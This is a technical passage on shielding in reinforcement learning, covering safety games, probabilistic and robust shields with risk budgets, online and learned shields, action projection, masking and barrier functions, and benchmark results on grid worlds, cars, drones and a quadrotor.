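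The shield's method of replacing unsafe actions must also stay the same throughout training. The choice of replacement may be random, but the probabilities must not change. If an engineer loosens the shield halfway through, the learner faces a new decision process and the guarantee applies only from then on. Learners that use neural networks usually have no proof of convergence even without a shield, so the experiments matter more for them than this theorem.

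### Four experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tried their shields in four domains, using an ordinary desktop computer.

| Task | Time to compute the shield | Learning with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Robot in a 9×9 grid | 2 s | Faster |
| Robot in a 15×9 grid with a moving opponent | 0.6 s | Best path found in only one setting |
| Car driving round a block | 2 s | Faster |
| Seaquest | Not reported | Unchanged |
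| Water tank | Under 1 s | Same final policy, reached much sooner |

In the grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order without hitting a wall. The smaller grid also had bombs, on which the robot could stay for at most two steps in a row, and the larger one had an opponent that circled the centre. Only the unshielded learners ever had a negative total reward, because they received penalties for violations. In the smaller grid, the shielded learner and the unshielded learner with the ordinary penalty both reached the maximum reward, but the unshielded learner with a larger penalty never did.

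In the larger grid, only the learner that submitted rankings of three actions and received no penalty for corrections found the best path. Learners that proposed one action at a time, or that were penalised, learned a longer path. Some of the gain in learning speed comes from extra updates. If the shield rejects all three actions in a ranking, the learner can make four updates from a single step, one for each rejected action and one for the executed action. The comparison therefore does not isolate the benefit of avoiding unsafe states.

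The car moved 3 pixels per step through a square of 480 by 480 pixels and could turn by at most 7.5 degrees per step. The learner, a deep Q-network, chose among eight headings. Its shield received only the sides of the car on which a wall was less than 60 pixels away. This is enough because the car's tightest turn has a radius of about 23 pixels, so even a car heading straight at a wall has room to turn aside. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of the experiment. Because the speed was constant, this shield did not have to account for braking distances, the main difficulty in the racing task.

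In Seaquest, the player's submarine collects divers and fights off enemies. The shield enforced two rules: surface before the oxygen runs out, and do not surface with plenty of oxygen and no divers on board. The learner never broke either rule, and its score was about the same as without the shield. The rules leave the fighting entirely to the learner, which may be why they had little effect on its score.

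For the water tank, Alshiekh and colleagues invented an energy cost with several local minima, so a learner could get stuck at a mediocre level. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and SARSA, found the best policy with and without the shield, but needed far fewer episodes with it. The conference version replaces Seaquest with a Pac-Man-style maze. The shield for the maze took less than 7 seconds to compute, and Alshiekh and colleagues report that the shielded player cleared the maze from the first episode.

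Later experiments suggest that a shield speeds up learning most when avoiding danger is the hard part of the task. Könighofer and colleagues trained a simulated drone to deliver packages while a second drone might try to ram it. The shielded learner had no collisions and converged in a fraction of the time the unshielded learner took. The unshielded learner eventually earned a similar reward, but only after many collisions. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes a comparable grid world in which the unshielded learner never learned to escape its pursuer, and its reward stayed low. The shielded learner only had to find a route, because the method for escaping the pursuer was computed before training began.

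A shield can also slow learning. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a restrictive shield keeps the learner from experiencing unsafe states, and that this experience may help it to generalise. The final policy may also perform worse. Brorholt and colleagues trained simulated cars to follow one another as closely as possible, and scored each policy by the gaps between them, with lower scores being better. The best unshielded policy scored 16,854, and the best shielded one 26,435. The unshielded cars did better by driving very close together, at the risk of a crash.

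### What happens when the model is wrong

The proof of correctness covers only environments that fit the model. If the supply pipe delivers up to 3 litres a second instead of 2, three seconds can add 9 litres, and the room can flood even though the shield allows the valve to open at 93 litres. Once the shield observes a change that the model excludes, it enters the paradise state, where every action counts as winning, so it stops restricting the learner just when the model has failed. A designer should therefore add a fallback for this case. Könighofer and colleagues suggest a fixed action such as braking or landing.

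In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) describe a case where an assumption fails. A pump in a mine must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, which it could ignite. The engineer assumes that the two never occur together. If they do, no action satisfies both rules, and the shield's behaviour is undefined. Their system monitors such assumptions, pauses the learner when one fails, and uses a logic-based learning program to repair the specification before computing a new shield. It weakens the assumptions first, and the safety requirements only if it must. Because the mine's two rules can conflict, the engineer may end up with a weaker rule than the one originally written, but a person can read the repair and check which requirement changed. In tests on the mine pump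 and on Seaquest, learners with such a shield earned near-optimal rewards and complied fully with the specification.

The shield also depends on correct observations. In Seaquest, it read the oxygen level and depth directly from the simulator, while the learner received only the screen image. A real vehicle has no simulator to read from, and Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

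### How quickly the game grows

The number of game states multiplies with every variable. Two water tanks with separate valves have $600^2 = 360{,}000$ combinations, and three have 216 million. Shorter time steps also add states. A valve that must hold its setting for $n$ steps needs $2n$ automaton states, so if the controller acted ten times a second, the three-second rule would take 60 states instead of 6. *A Symbolic Approach to Safety LTL Synthesis* (2017) gives a worst case that is doubly exponential, where the number of states can grow like $2^{2^m}$ for a formula of length $m$.

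Brorholt and colleagues encountered this limit with only three cars in a line. The front car drove independently, and the shield had to keep the other two from colliding or falling more than 200 metres behind. They stopped the computation after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. When they cut the maximum gap to 50 metres, it finished in 78 minutes.

Computing a separate shield for each car took 3 seconds for the same reduced problem. No car can prevent the one behind from hitting it, so Brorholt and colleagues let each car's shield assume that the car behind will keep its distance, which that car's own shield guarantees. With the full 200 metres, one shield took 6.5 seconds to compute, and copies of it protected all nine controlled cars in a line of ten. Separate shields cannot coordinate, so they may forbid some combinations of actions that would be safe together. An engineer also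 has to find suitable assumptions by hand.

The other main remedy is to leave out whatever does not affect safety. Könighofer and colleagues write that current methods can handle environments with billions of states. The software that most engineers could use is more limited. Pranger and Könighofer's library, TempestPy, connects a shield generator to standard reinforcement learning code, but it stores every state individually, so it suits only small problems. The user also has to write the model in a specialised language, except for a family of grid worlds that the library translates automatically.

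For the racing car, a model would need at least the position along the track, the distance from the centre line, the heading, the forward and sideways speeds, the rate of turn and the steering angle. If each of these seven variables had 100 values, the model would have $10^{14}$ states. A cruder model would be easier to solve, but it would have to assume the worst possible grip in every bend, and the shield would then limit the car to speeds that are safe with that grip.

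## Shields that allow a stated risk or learn the model

A shield computed from the safety game does not account for how likely each outcome is. If a car can slide off the road at every speed, even if only once in a million bends, the shield permits no action.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) points out that a risk-free policy may not exist when outcomes are random. Where one does exist, insisting on it can keep the learner from exploring. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in a 5-by-3 grid with slippery patches and a pit. A shield that ruled out every possible violation allowed only 2% of the actions of an agent that pursued reward and ignored safety.

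### The risk of an action

A *probabilistic shield* tolerates a stated amount of risk. For each action, it needs the lowest violation probability that the learner could still achieve after taking it:

$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{\min}(s').$$

Here $V_{\min}(s')$ is the probability of a violation if the learner behaves as safely as possible from state $s'$ onwards. It equals 1 if $s'$ is a violation. A program called a *probabilistic model checker* computes these values by working backwards, much as in the safety game, but it weights each outcome by its probability instead of assuming the worst one. The shield blocks every action whose risk exceeds a threshold. If every action's risk exceeds the threshold, the shield allows only the least risky action.

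Suppose a car has to take two bends on a wet road. In each bend it leaves the road with probability 1% if it drives slowly and 4% if it drives fast. The overall risk of driving fast in the first bend is $0.04 + 0.96 \times 0.01 = 0.0496$, because a car that gets through can still take the second bend slowly.

| Bend | Action | Chance of leaving the road there | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Slow | 1% | 1.99% |
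| First | Fast | 4% | 4.96% |
| Second | Slow | 1% | 1% |
| Second | Fast | 4% | 4% |

The shield allows all four actions at a threshold of 6% and only the slow ones at 3%. At 1.5%, no action in the first bend meets the threshold, so the shield falls back on driving slowly. A shield that allowed no risk would block all four actions.

Jansen and colleagues use a relative threshold, which allows an action if $\delta$ times its risk is no higher than the risk of the safest action. At $\delta = 1$ only the safest actions remain, and at $\delta = 0$ the shield blocks nothing. With $\delta = 0.3$, the car may drive fast in the first bend, since $0.3 \times 4.96 \approx 1.49$ is below the safest action's risk of 1.99, but not in the second, since $0.3 \times 4 = 1.2$ is above the safest action's risk of 1. A relative threshold adapts to states in which every action is dangerous. Its weakness is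 that if the safest action has no risk, it blocks every action that has any, for every $\delta$ above zero.

Jansen and colleagues keep the calculation manageable by leaving rewards out of the model and estimating the behaviour of other moving agents from observations in small test areas. In their experiments, the reduced models were at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full ones. On Pac-Man and a task with warehouse robots, shielded learners needed far fewer episodes than unshielded ones.

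### From a grid world to a shield

Pranger and Könighofer's software automates these steps for one family of small environments. The user first defines a grid world in their *MiniGridSafe*, which adds slippery tiles and other moving agents to a popular collection of grid worlds. A single command translates the grid world into PRISM, a language for describing probabilistic systems. TempestPy then computes the risk of every action in every state once, before training starts. The user sets a risk threshold, and during training the software hides from the learner any action whose risk exceeds it. For environments outside these grid worlds, the user must also supply a function that matches each observation to one of the model's states.

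In Pranger and Könighofer's *slippery cliff* world, an agent has to reach a goal without sliding into lava. On a slippery tile, it slides with probability 0.1, either north or south depending on how the tile tilts. It earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for entering the lava. They trained agents with shield thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 and without a shield, five times each.

Both shields kept the agent away from the lava, at a distance that depended on the threshold. The shielded learners earned high rewards early in training and had only a few violations. The unshielded learner also reached a reasonable reward, but it kept falling into the lava throughout training. The software generates the model from the environment itself, so the model is exact and the experiment tests shielding under ideal conditions.

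A threshold of 0.01 limits the risk of each action. An episode contains many actions, so more than one episode in a hundred may end in the lava.

### How small risks add up

The two bends show the problem. With a threshold of 6%, the shield allows the car to drive fast in the first bend, on the assumption that it will drive slowly in the second. In the second bend, the shield considers only the road ahead and allows the car to drive fast again. The risk of the whole run is then

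$$0.04 + 0.96 \times 0.04 = 0.0784,$$

or 7.84%, although neither action exceeded the threshold.

Longer runs make this worse. Over 50 such bends, even a car that always drives slowly leaves the road with probability $1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39\%$. The risk over the whole run would exceed any reasonable threshold from the start, so the shield would allow only the safest action. Designers therefore often calculate the risk over only the next few steps. But if the shield calculates the risk for only the next bend, the 6% threshold lets the car drive fast in all 50, and a car that does so leaves the road with probability 87%.

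Heck and colleagues study how a shield can limit the risk of a whole run. In the example, the car can afford one fast bend but not two, so what the shield should allow in the second bend depends on what the car did in the first. The shield needs a memory. One way to provide it is to add up the extra risk taken so far and allow an action only while

$$\sum_k \Pr(h_k)\,\big(\text{risk}(s_k,a_k) - V_{\min}(s_k)\big) \;\le\; \nu - V_{\min}(s_0),$$

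where $\nu$ is the limit for the run and $\Pr(h_k)$ is the probability of having reached step $k$ in this way. For $\nu = 6\%$, the car may take $6 - 1.99 = 4.01$ percentage points of extra risk. A fast first bend uses 2.97. A fast second bend would add $0.96 \times 3 = 2.88$ and exceed the limit, so the shield blocks it.

This rule, the *optimistic shield*, works for the two bends because every car that stays on the road passes through both. It can fail where chance decides which way a run goes. Suppose a car comes to a fork and goes left or right with equal probability. On either road it can drive safely or take a shortcut that always ends in a crash, and the run's crash risk is limited to 50%. A learner that would take the shortcut on only one of the roads is within the limit, but one that would take it on both is certain to crash. The optimistic shield allows both shortcuts because it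 counts an extra risk of $0.5 \times 1 = 50\%$ on whichever road the car is on.

A shield of this kind cannot avoid the dilemma, because when the learner proposes the left shortcut, the shield cannot observe what the learner would have done on the right. If the shield blocks either shortcut, it interferes with a learner that was within the limit, and if it allows both, another learner can exceed the limit. Heck and colleagues prove that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment with only five states in which no shield can both keep every learner within the limit and avoid interfering with those that already are. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield can do both when no risk is allowed.

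Heck and colleagues prefer to keep the safety guarantee, even if the shield restricts the learner more. Their *pessimistic shield* assumes that the learner would have made the worst possible choices in the states that chance could have led it to but did not. In the fork, it blocks both shortcuts. It is always safe, but in their experiments it was about as restrictive as a shield that tolerates no risk.

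Their better solution starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then goes through the recorded choices one by one. It adds a choice only if even the most dangerous policy that the enlarged shield would allow stays within the limit. In the fork, it accepts whichever shortcut comes first in the records and rejects the other. The order matters because accepting a useless choice early can leave too little of the allowed risk for a better one later.

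The shield can also start allowing more choices during operation. It blocks a new choice the first time the agent tries it and may allow it from the next episode on. This delay is necessary because a shield that could allow a choice immediately would allow the left shortcut in runs that go left and the right shortcut in runs that go right.

Heck and colleagues compared the shields on a simulated drone that delivers packages. The table gives their results for an agent trained only for reward, with a limit of 20%.

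| Shield | Violation probability | Share of actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 100% |
| No risk tolerated | 0% | 21% |
| Fixed allowance at each step | 24% | 100% |
| Built from recorded runs | 20% | 66% |
| Built during operation | 16% | 54% |

In a power-management task with a 5% limit on the probability of a violation, the fixed allowance had no effect, and the probability stayed at 48%. The shield built from recorded runs reduced it to 5% and still allowed 85% of actions. Building such a shield can take tens of thousands of recorded choices, and the guarantee holds only if all the probabilities are known exactly.

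### Giving the learner a risk budget

The fork is a dilemma only because the shield has no information about the learner's plans. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds safety information to the state that the learner observes, and guarantees safety throughout training if the safety-relevant probabilities are known. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* develops this approach with an explicit *violation budget*, the maximum probability of a violation allowed over the rest of the run.

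At each step, the learner chooses an action and also divides its budget $y$ among the possible next states. Each next state $s'$ receives a budget $v(s')$, which must be at least the lowest risk achievable from there, and a violation always costs 1. The shield accepts the choice if the expected budget does not grow:

$$\sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') \le y.$$

With a budget of 6%, a car that takes the first bend fast can keep at most $(0.06 - 0.04)/0.96 \approx 2.1\%$ for the second, which is enough to take it slowly but not fast. If the car takes the first bend slowly, it keeps up to $0.05/0.99 \approx 5.1\%$ and may take the second one fast. At the fork, the learner has to divide its 50% budget before chance decides the road. It can give a budget of 1 to the left road and 0 to the right, or the reverse, but not 1 to both.

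*ProSh* (2025) uses a similar risk budget without a model. It estimates the risk of a backup policy with a learned critic, so its guarantee depends on the critic's accuracy. The theory focuses on deterministic environments.

### When the probabilities are uncertain

An engineer who has only data can estimate each probability with a margin of error. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* replaces every unknown probability with an interval and assumes that an opponent chooses the value within it. The shield allows an action only if the expected budget stays within bounds under the worst probabilities in the intervals. This opponent is weaker than the one in the safety game because it can make a rare accident somewhat more likely but cannot cause one at will.

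Suppose the true probabilities in the example of the two bends are unknown and the limit for the run is 6%. The upper ends of the intervals then determine what the shield allows.

| Upper end for slow | Upper end for fast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 10% | No shield exists, since two slow bends could reach 7.8% |
| 2% | 6% | The car must take both bends slowly, since one fast bend could bring the total to 7.9% |
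| 1.2% | 4.5% | The car may take one bend fast, with a total risk of at most 5.6% |

Collecting more samples narrows the intervals, so the shield becomes less strict, but the 6% limit applies in every row. The intervals are computed with the standard Clopper–Pearson method. If an action causes no violations in 100 trials, the 95% interval for its violation probability still extends to 3.6%. With no violations in 1,000 trials, it extends to 0.37%. Each interval has to be wider than this if all of them together are to be correct with 95% confidence.

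No number of samples can prove that a transition is impossible, so the engineer has to know which transitions can occur or state a minimum probability for those that can. With such a minimum, enough samples make it very unlikely that a possible transition has never appeared.

The paper proves that the shield is *sound*, meaning that if the true probabilities lie within the intervals, every policy that respects the budget stays within the limit during and after training. The shield is also *optimal*: for every policy that is safe under all the probabilities in the intervals, it permits one that gets at least as much reward, apart from a small loss if the computed risks are only approximate. While the intervals are wide, the best permitted policy may get much less reward than the best policy that is safe in the real environment. This gap closes as the intervals shrink. If the shield uses a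 simplified model, the optimality proof also requires that the simplified history determine the full one.

The experiments used two versions each of a media-streaming task, Pac-Man and a grid world with bombs, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for every action in every state. The robust shields were as safe as required wherever they could be built, even with small samples, where shields without a margin of error often failed. The robust shields earned lower rewards with few samples but came close to a shield with perfect knowledge as the number of samples grew. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, the smallest samples left the intervals too wide for any shield to meet the limit.

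The samples came from a simulator, which could run any action in any state, including dangerous ones. Collecting this data on a real car would cause crashes. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses a fixed set of existing data, and guarantees with high confidence that each action the shield allows meets the risk threshold in the real environment.

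### Computing risk during operation

A shield computed in advance covers every state, including many that the learner never reaches. *Online shielding* computes risks only for the states that could come up soon. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020) introduced the method, and *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) extended the experiments. For example, a service robot driving along a corridor makes no decisions until it reaches the end. The shield uses that time to compute the risk of each possible turn, accounting for where other robots may have moved by then.

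Könighofer and colleagues tested this on a two-player version of the game Snake, where each player has to collect apples without hitting the other snake or itself. In the worst case, looking 17 steps ahead took less than a second and looking 20 steps ahead took about three seconds, and the time grew exponentially from there. The shield that Jansen and colleagues computed in advance for a map of similar size looked only 10 steps ahead and took about six hours.

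With a lookahead of 15 steps, a simple learner never lost a training game through a collision. It later won 96 out of 100 games with its shield, while a learner trained without one won 54. The method's computation time has no upper limit, so it suits machines that can wait for an answer, such as a robot at a junction, but not a racing car approaching a bend.

The learners themselves did not become safe. Könighofer and colleagues trained a more aggressive player, which had to get close to its opponent to cut it off, and then ran each trained policy for 1,000 games.

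| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield | 698 | 906 |
| Shield, with a penalty for each blocked action | 776 | 919 |

The learner trained without a shield did best in tests without one, because it had experienced collisions and learned to avoid them. The penalty helped only partly, possibly because the shield blocks an action several steps before the collision it might cause, so the learner struggles to connect the two.

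A limited lookahead can also miss a danger. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) tested a learner that chooses between two roads and then follows its choice for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other is risky but gives more reward. With lookaheads of 6 to 75 steps, the learner ended up on the risky road, and 40% of episodes were unsafe. With lookaheads of 100 steps or more, it took the safe road, and its reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12.

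### Learning the model during training

Online shielding still needs a model of how the other agents behave. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) describes *dynamic shielding*, which starts with a safety rule but no model. It records sequences of events during training and arranges them as a tree that branches where they differ. An algorithm then merges points in the tree that have behaved alike for long enough, which produces a small automaton. The program computes a shield from this automaton as in the safety game, and repeats the process as more data arrives.

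Merging lets the shield block some dangerous actions in places where the learner has never tried them. If driving straight ahead at one wall caused a crash, the shield also blocks that action in another place that has looked the same so far. Requiring a long stretch of agreement prevents hasty merging early in training, when a shield based on little data could forbid harmless actions.

When the model has no information about an action, the shield treats that action as safe, because otherwise the learner could not explore. Violations therefore continue while the model is incomplete. Waga and colleagues prove safety only for a model that covers the real system's behaviour. Their method reaches such a model in the limit if the learner eventually tries every available action and the episodes are long enough. They also assume that the outcome is fixed once the controller and the environment have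 chosen their actions.

On a simulated racing track seen from above, an unshielded learner drove off the road and kept spinning in about 180 episodes during 200,000 steps. Dynamic shielding cut this to roughly 41, and the best controller from each run scored 622 on average, compared with 376 without a shield. The method helped much less with a robot sharing a small grid with another that moved randomly. Unsafe episodes fell only from 6,996 to 5,623, and the final controller was safe in 73% of test episodes, compared with 80% without a shield. Waga and colleagues suspect that the merging also ruled out useful actions. Rebuilding the shield added as much as two and a half hours to training.

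Brorholt and colleagues combine learning during training with risk thresholds. They assume the engineer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The program counts the outcomes of each action, turns the counts into probability intervals, and recomputes the shield, by default every 1,000 episodes. If the data put an action's risk between 10% and 30% and the threshold is 20%, a robust shield blocks the action, while an optimistic shield, which uses the lower end of the interval, allows it.

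The optimistic shield lets the learner try dangerous actions until the data show that they are dangerous. The robust shield treats untried actions the same as actions known to be risky, so it may block a safe route and keep the learner from collecting the data that would show the route is safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the learner ignore the shield in 5% of steps and pick any action at random, which causes some violations during training.

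In most of the five simulated environments, this shield had about as many violations during training as one given the true probabilities. The largest gain was in a task where an agent had to visit checkpoints close to a gravity well without being dragged in. The final policy was unsafe in about 4% of episodes and earned a reward of 8, while the unshielded learner was unsafe in 99% and earned 30. A shield given the true probabilities reached similar safety with a reward of 20, so much of the lost reward was due to the imperfect model.

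In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, the robust shield's final policy was unsafe in 8% of episodes, above the 5% threshold. The learner had found a mediocre route early on and had more data for it than for any other. That made the route look comparatively safe, so the shield kept the learner on it, even though a safer one may have existed.

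## Replacing, projecting or masking an unsafe action

Most shields in the last two sections chose from a short list of actions, such as opening or closing a valve. A car's acceleration can take any value in a range, so the designer has to decide what the car does when the learner proposes an unsafe value. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish three options: replace the action with a safe one, project it to the nearest safe one, or mask unsafe actions so the learner can choose only safe ones.

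### One proposal, three outcomes

Suppose the learner can set a car's acceleration to any value between −5 and 5 m/s², and a wall ahead makes every value above 1 unsafe. The learner proposes 3.

*Action replacement* executes a safe proposal $a$ unchanged and substitutes another action $\psi(s)$ for an unsafe one:

$$\tilde a = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } a \in A_s \\ \psi(s) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

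where $A_s$ is the set of safe actions in state $s$ and $\tilde a$ is the executed action. The substitute can be a random draw from $A_s$, here any value from −5 to 1, or the baseline controller's action, say −2. Neither depends on the value that the learner proposed. (A learner that submits a ranking of actions, as in Alshiekh and colleagues' shields, makes the substitute less arbitrary.)

*Action projection* executes the safe action closest to the proposal:

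$$\tilde a = \arg\min_{\hat a \in A_s} \|\hat a - a\|.$$

In the example, this is 1.

*Action masking* changes what the learner can choose in the first place. For a continuous range, Krasowski and colleagues compress the whole range into the safe one:

$$\tilde a = \min A_s + (a - \min A)\,\frac{\max A_s - \min A_s}{\max A - \min A},$$

where $A$ is the full range. A proposal of 3 becomes $-5 + 8 \times 6/10 = -0.2$. Safe proposals change too, so −1 becomes −2.6. With a finite list of actions, the program sets the probability of each unsafe action to zero and scales up the rest. If a policy brakes, coasts and accelerates with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and accelerating is unsafe, it now brakes with probability 0.4 and coasts with 0.6.

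Krasowski and colleagues' continuous mask only works if the safe set is a box with the same centre as the full range of actions. In the example, the largest such set runs from −1 to 1, so the car could no longer brake hard. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) removes this restriction. Its *ray mask* draws a line from the centre of the safe set through the proposed action and shrinks the line until it fits inside the safe set. This works for any convex set, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points.

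Replacing an unsafe action with one from a controller is the least demanding option, because it needs only a safety check and one safe action. Random replacement and masking need the whole set of safe actions, which may take too long to compute while the machine is running.

### Barrier functions: braking as the margin shrinks

One common way to define the safe set for projection is a *control barrier function*. This is a function $h$ of the state that is zero or positive wherever the system is safe. The rule is that $h$ may shrink only in proportion to its own size:

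$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\kappa h.$$

As $h$ approaches zero, its permitted rate of decrease also approaches zero, so $h$ never becomes negative.

For a car at distance $d$ from a wall, with speed $v$ and brakes that can slow it by 5 m/s², a suitable function is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop:

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{10}.$$

At acceleration $a$, this margin changes at the rate $-v - va/5$. Putting this into the rule and solving for $a$ gives

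$$a \le 5\left(\frac{\kappa h}{v} - 1\right).$$

Suppose the car travels at 10 m/s and the wall is 22 m away. An emergency stop takes 10 m, so $h = 12$. With $\kappa = 1$ per second, the acceleration limit is $5 \times (1.2 - 1) = 1$ m/s², as in the example above. At the same speed, the limit falls to 0 at 20 m from the wall, −2.5 m/s² at 15 m and −5 m/s² (full braking) at 10 m. Bastani's model predictive shield would let this car hold its speed until emergency braking was the only way to stop in time. A larger $\kappa$ brings the barrier function closer to that behaviour.

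If $h$ were the distance $d$ alone, its rate of change would be $-v$, which does not depend on the present acceleration, so the rule could not limit the acceleration. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, handle such cases by adding a velocity term. For controllers that act in discrete steps, they use the rule $h_{t+1} \ge (1-\eta)h_t$, where $\eta$ is the largest share of the margin that the system may lose in one step.

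When the action has several components, projection becomes an optimisation problem. If the action enters the dynamics linearly, this is a quadratic program, which can be solved quickly. The designer needs a model of the dynamics, a bound on its error, and a suitable $h$, which is hard to find when obstacles move.

A model learned from data can fail here in a way that ordinary validation does not reveal. Kushwaha and Biron fitted models to recorded flights of simulated quadrotors and added a safety margin meant to cover 95% of the prediction errors. The margin achieved this on new flights by the policy that had supplied the data, but coverage was as low as 3% on policies trained with reinforcement learning. The original policy had added very little random variation to its actions, so the fit could not separate the effect of an action from the effect of the state that prompted it. For one of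 the four motors, the model predicted a push in the wrong direction. Collecting data with much more random variation raised coverage to between 88% and 96%.

### Predictive safety filters: finding a way out

A *predictive safety filter* needs no barrier function. At each step, it searches for a plan of $L$ actions whose first action is as close as possible to the learner's proposal:

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{L-1}} \|a_0 - a\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_{k+1} = f(s_k, a_k),\;\; s_k \in X_{\text{safe}},\;\; s_L \in X_{\text{inv}}.$$

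Here $f$ is the model, and $X_{\text{safe}}$ and $X_{\text{inv}}$ are the safe states and the invariant set, as in Bastani's definition of a recoverable state. The machine executes only $a_0$, and the filter then plans again. If the search fails at some step, the machine continues with the previous plan.

In the wall example, accelerating at 3 m/s² for one step of 0.1 s leaves the car at 10.3 m/s and 21 m from the wall. The car could still stop within 10.6 m, so the filter executes the learner's proposal, which the barrier function would have cut to 1 m/s². However, stopping from 10 m/s takes 20 steps of full braking, so if the invariant set contains only stationary cars, a filter with a horizon shorter than 20 steps finds no plan.

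The filter needs a model, a bound on the model's errors, an invariant set with its controller, and enough computing power to solve the problem at every step. In practice, engineers relax some of these requirements. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) measured the model's errors on a real quadrotor and found many outliers. They set the bound at the mean error plus three standard deviations, which was less than half the largest error. They also let the filter exceed the constraints slightly, at a penalty, so that the problem always had a solution. In their simulated training runs, 0.22% of steps broke a constraint, compared with 83% for an ordinary learner.

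### How each option distorts exploration

At the start of training, a learner might propose accelerations spread evenly between −5 and 5, so 40% of them would exceed the limit of 1.

| Option | What the car executes |
|---|---|
| Random replacement | Values spread evenly from −5 to 1 |
| Replacement by the controller | −2 in 40% of steps, otherwise values spread evenly from −5 to 1 |
| Projection | 1 in 40% of steps, otherwise values spread evenly from −5 to 1 |
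| Masking | Values spread evenly from −5 to 1 |

Random replacement and masking look the same here but differ once the learner prefers some actions over others. If the learner proposes values close to 3, masking produces accelerations close to −0.2, so small changes in the proposal still have small effects. Random replacement produces anything from full braking to gentle acceleration. Krasowski and colleagues note that random replacement encourages exploration but makes less use of what the learner already knows.

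Projection moves unsafe actions to the edge of the safe set, which tends to bring the machine into states with fewer safe actions. Krasowski and colleagues found that the safe set could become very small after a few unsafe proposals in a row. A small rounding error can also make an action at the edge unsafe.

Projection also hides information from the learner. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. In the example, every proposal between 1 and 5 leads to the same next state and the same reward, so an accurate critic gives them all the same value. A learner that proposes 5 then gets no signal to move towards 1. Replacement by a controller has the same effect, which is why Cao and colleagues prefer a smooth blend. A less accurate critic can work better, because its errors may leave a slope for the learner to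 follow.

### Four ways to record a corrected step

After a correction, the learner has two actions it could store, the proposed one and the executed one. Suppose that projection has changed 3 to 1 and the car has received the reward $r$. Krasowski and colleagues list four kinds of record, where $p$ is a penalty for needing a correction:

| Record | Stored action | Stored reward |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | 3 | $r$ |
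| Proposed action with a penalty | 3 | $r - p$ |
| Executed action | 1 | $r$ |
| Both | 3 and 1, as separate steps | $r - p$ and $r$ |

In every case, the stored next state is the one that the car actually reached.

The first record treats the safety mechanism as part of the environment, much as CHEQ does when it stores the learner's own action. The record is accurate as long as the mechanism stays the same, because proposing 3 does lead to this result. The penalty in the second record counteracts aliasing. If $p$ is 0.1 times the squared size of the correction, a proposal of 5 is penalized by 1.6 and a proposal of 2 by 0.1, which encourages the learner to propose actions closer to the safe set.

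The suitable record depends on the learning algorithm. An *on-policy* learner, such as PPO, learns only from its own actions, so storing 1 after it proposed 3 would mislead it in the same way as storing a controller's actions during a takeover. An *off-policy* learner, such as soft actor-critic, can also learn from actions from other sources, so it can use any of the four records. Krasowski and colleagues recommend storing the proposed action with a penalty where possible, and storing the executed action only for off-policy learners.

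The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises training the critic on the executed action, because the critic would otherwise credit outcomes to actions the machine never performed. This is correct if the critic is meant to estimate the value of physical actions. But the actor's proposals must then pass through the safety mechanism before the critic evaluates them, much as Dodeja and colleagues add the base action to each proposed correction.

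A system that also learns a dynamics model needs both the proposed and the executed action. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stores the proposed action, with a penalty, to train the policy, and the executed action to train the model.

### The benchmark on a pendulum and a quadrotor

Krasowski and colleagues tested the three options on two simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum upright, and holding a quadrotor at a fixed point despite random disturbances. The quadrotor could move only in a vertical plane. For each task they computed one invariant set and used it for every method, so all methods had the same definition of a safe action. They used five algorithms: soft actor-critic, TD3 (another off-policy algorithm for continuous actions), a deep Q-network, and PPO with continuous and with discrete actions. They trained each configuration ten times.

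Learners with any of the three mechanisms had no violations. Without protection, TD3, soft actor-critic and continuous PPO still had violation rates of 94 to 96% on the quadrotor after training. Most configurations ended with similar rewards on the pendulum, so the quadrotor results are more informative. The table compares random replacement with projection on the quadrotor, for learners that stored the proposed action without a penalty. Rewards closer to zero are better.

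| Algorithm | Reward with replacement | Reward with projection | Steps corrected with replacement | Steps corrected with projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.39 | −0.31 | 23% | 47% |
| PPO, discrete | −0.13 | −0.34 | 2% | 46% |
| TD3 | −0.19 | −0.25 | 12% | 26% |
| Deep Q-network | −0.05 | −0.09 | 0% | 12% |
| Soft actor-critic | −0.15 | −0.20 | 5% | 52% |

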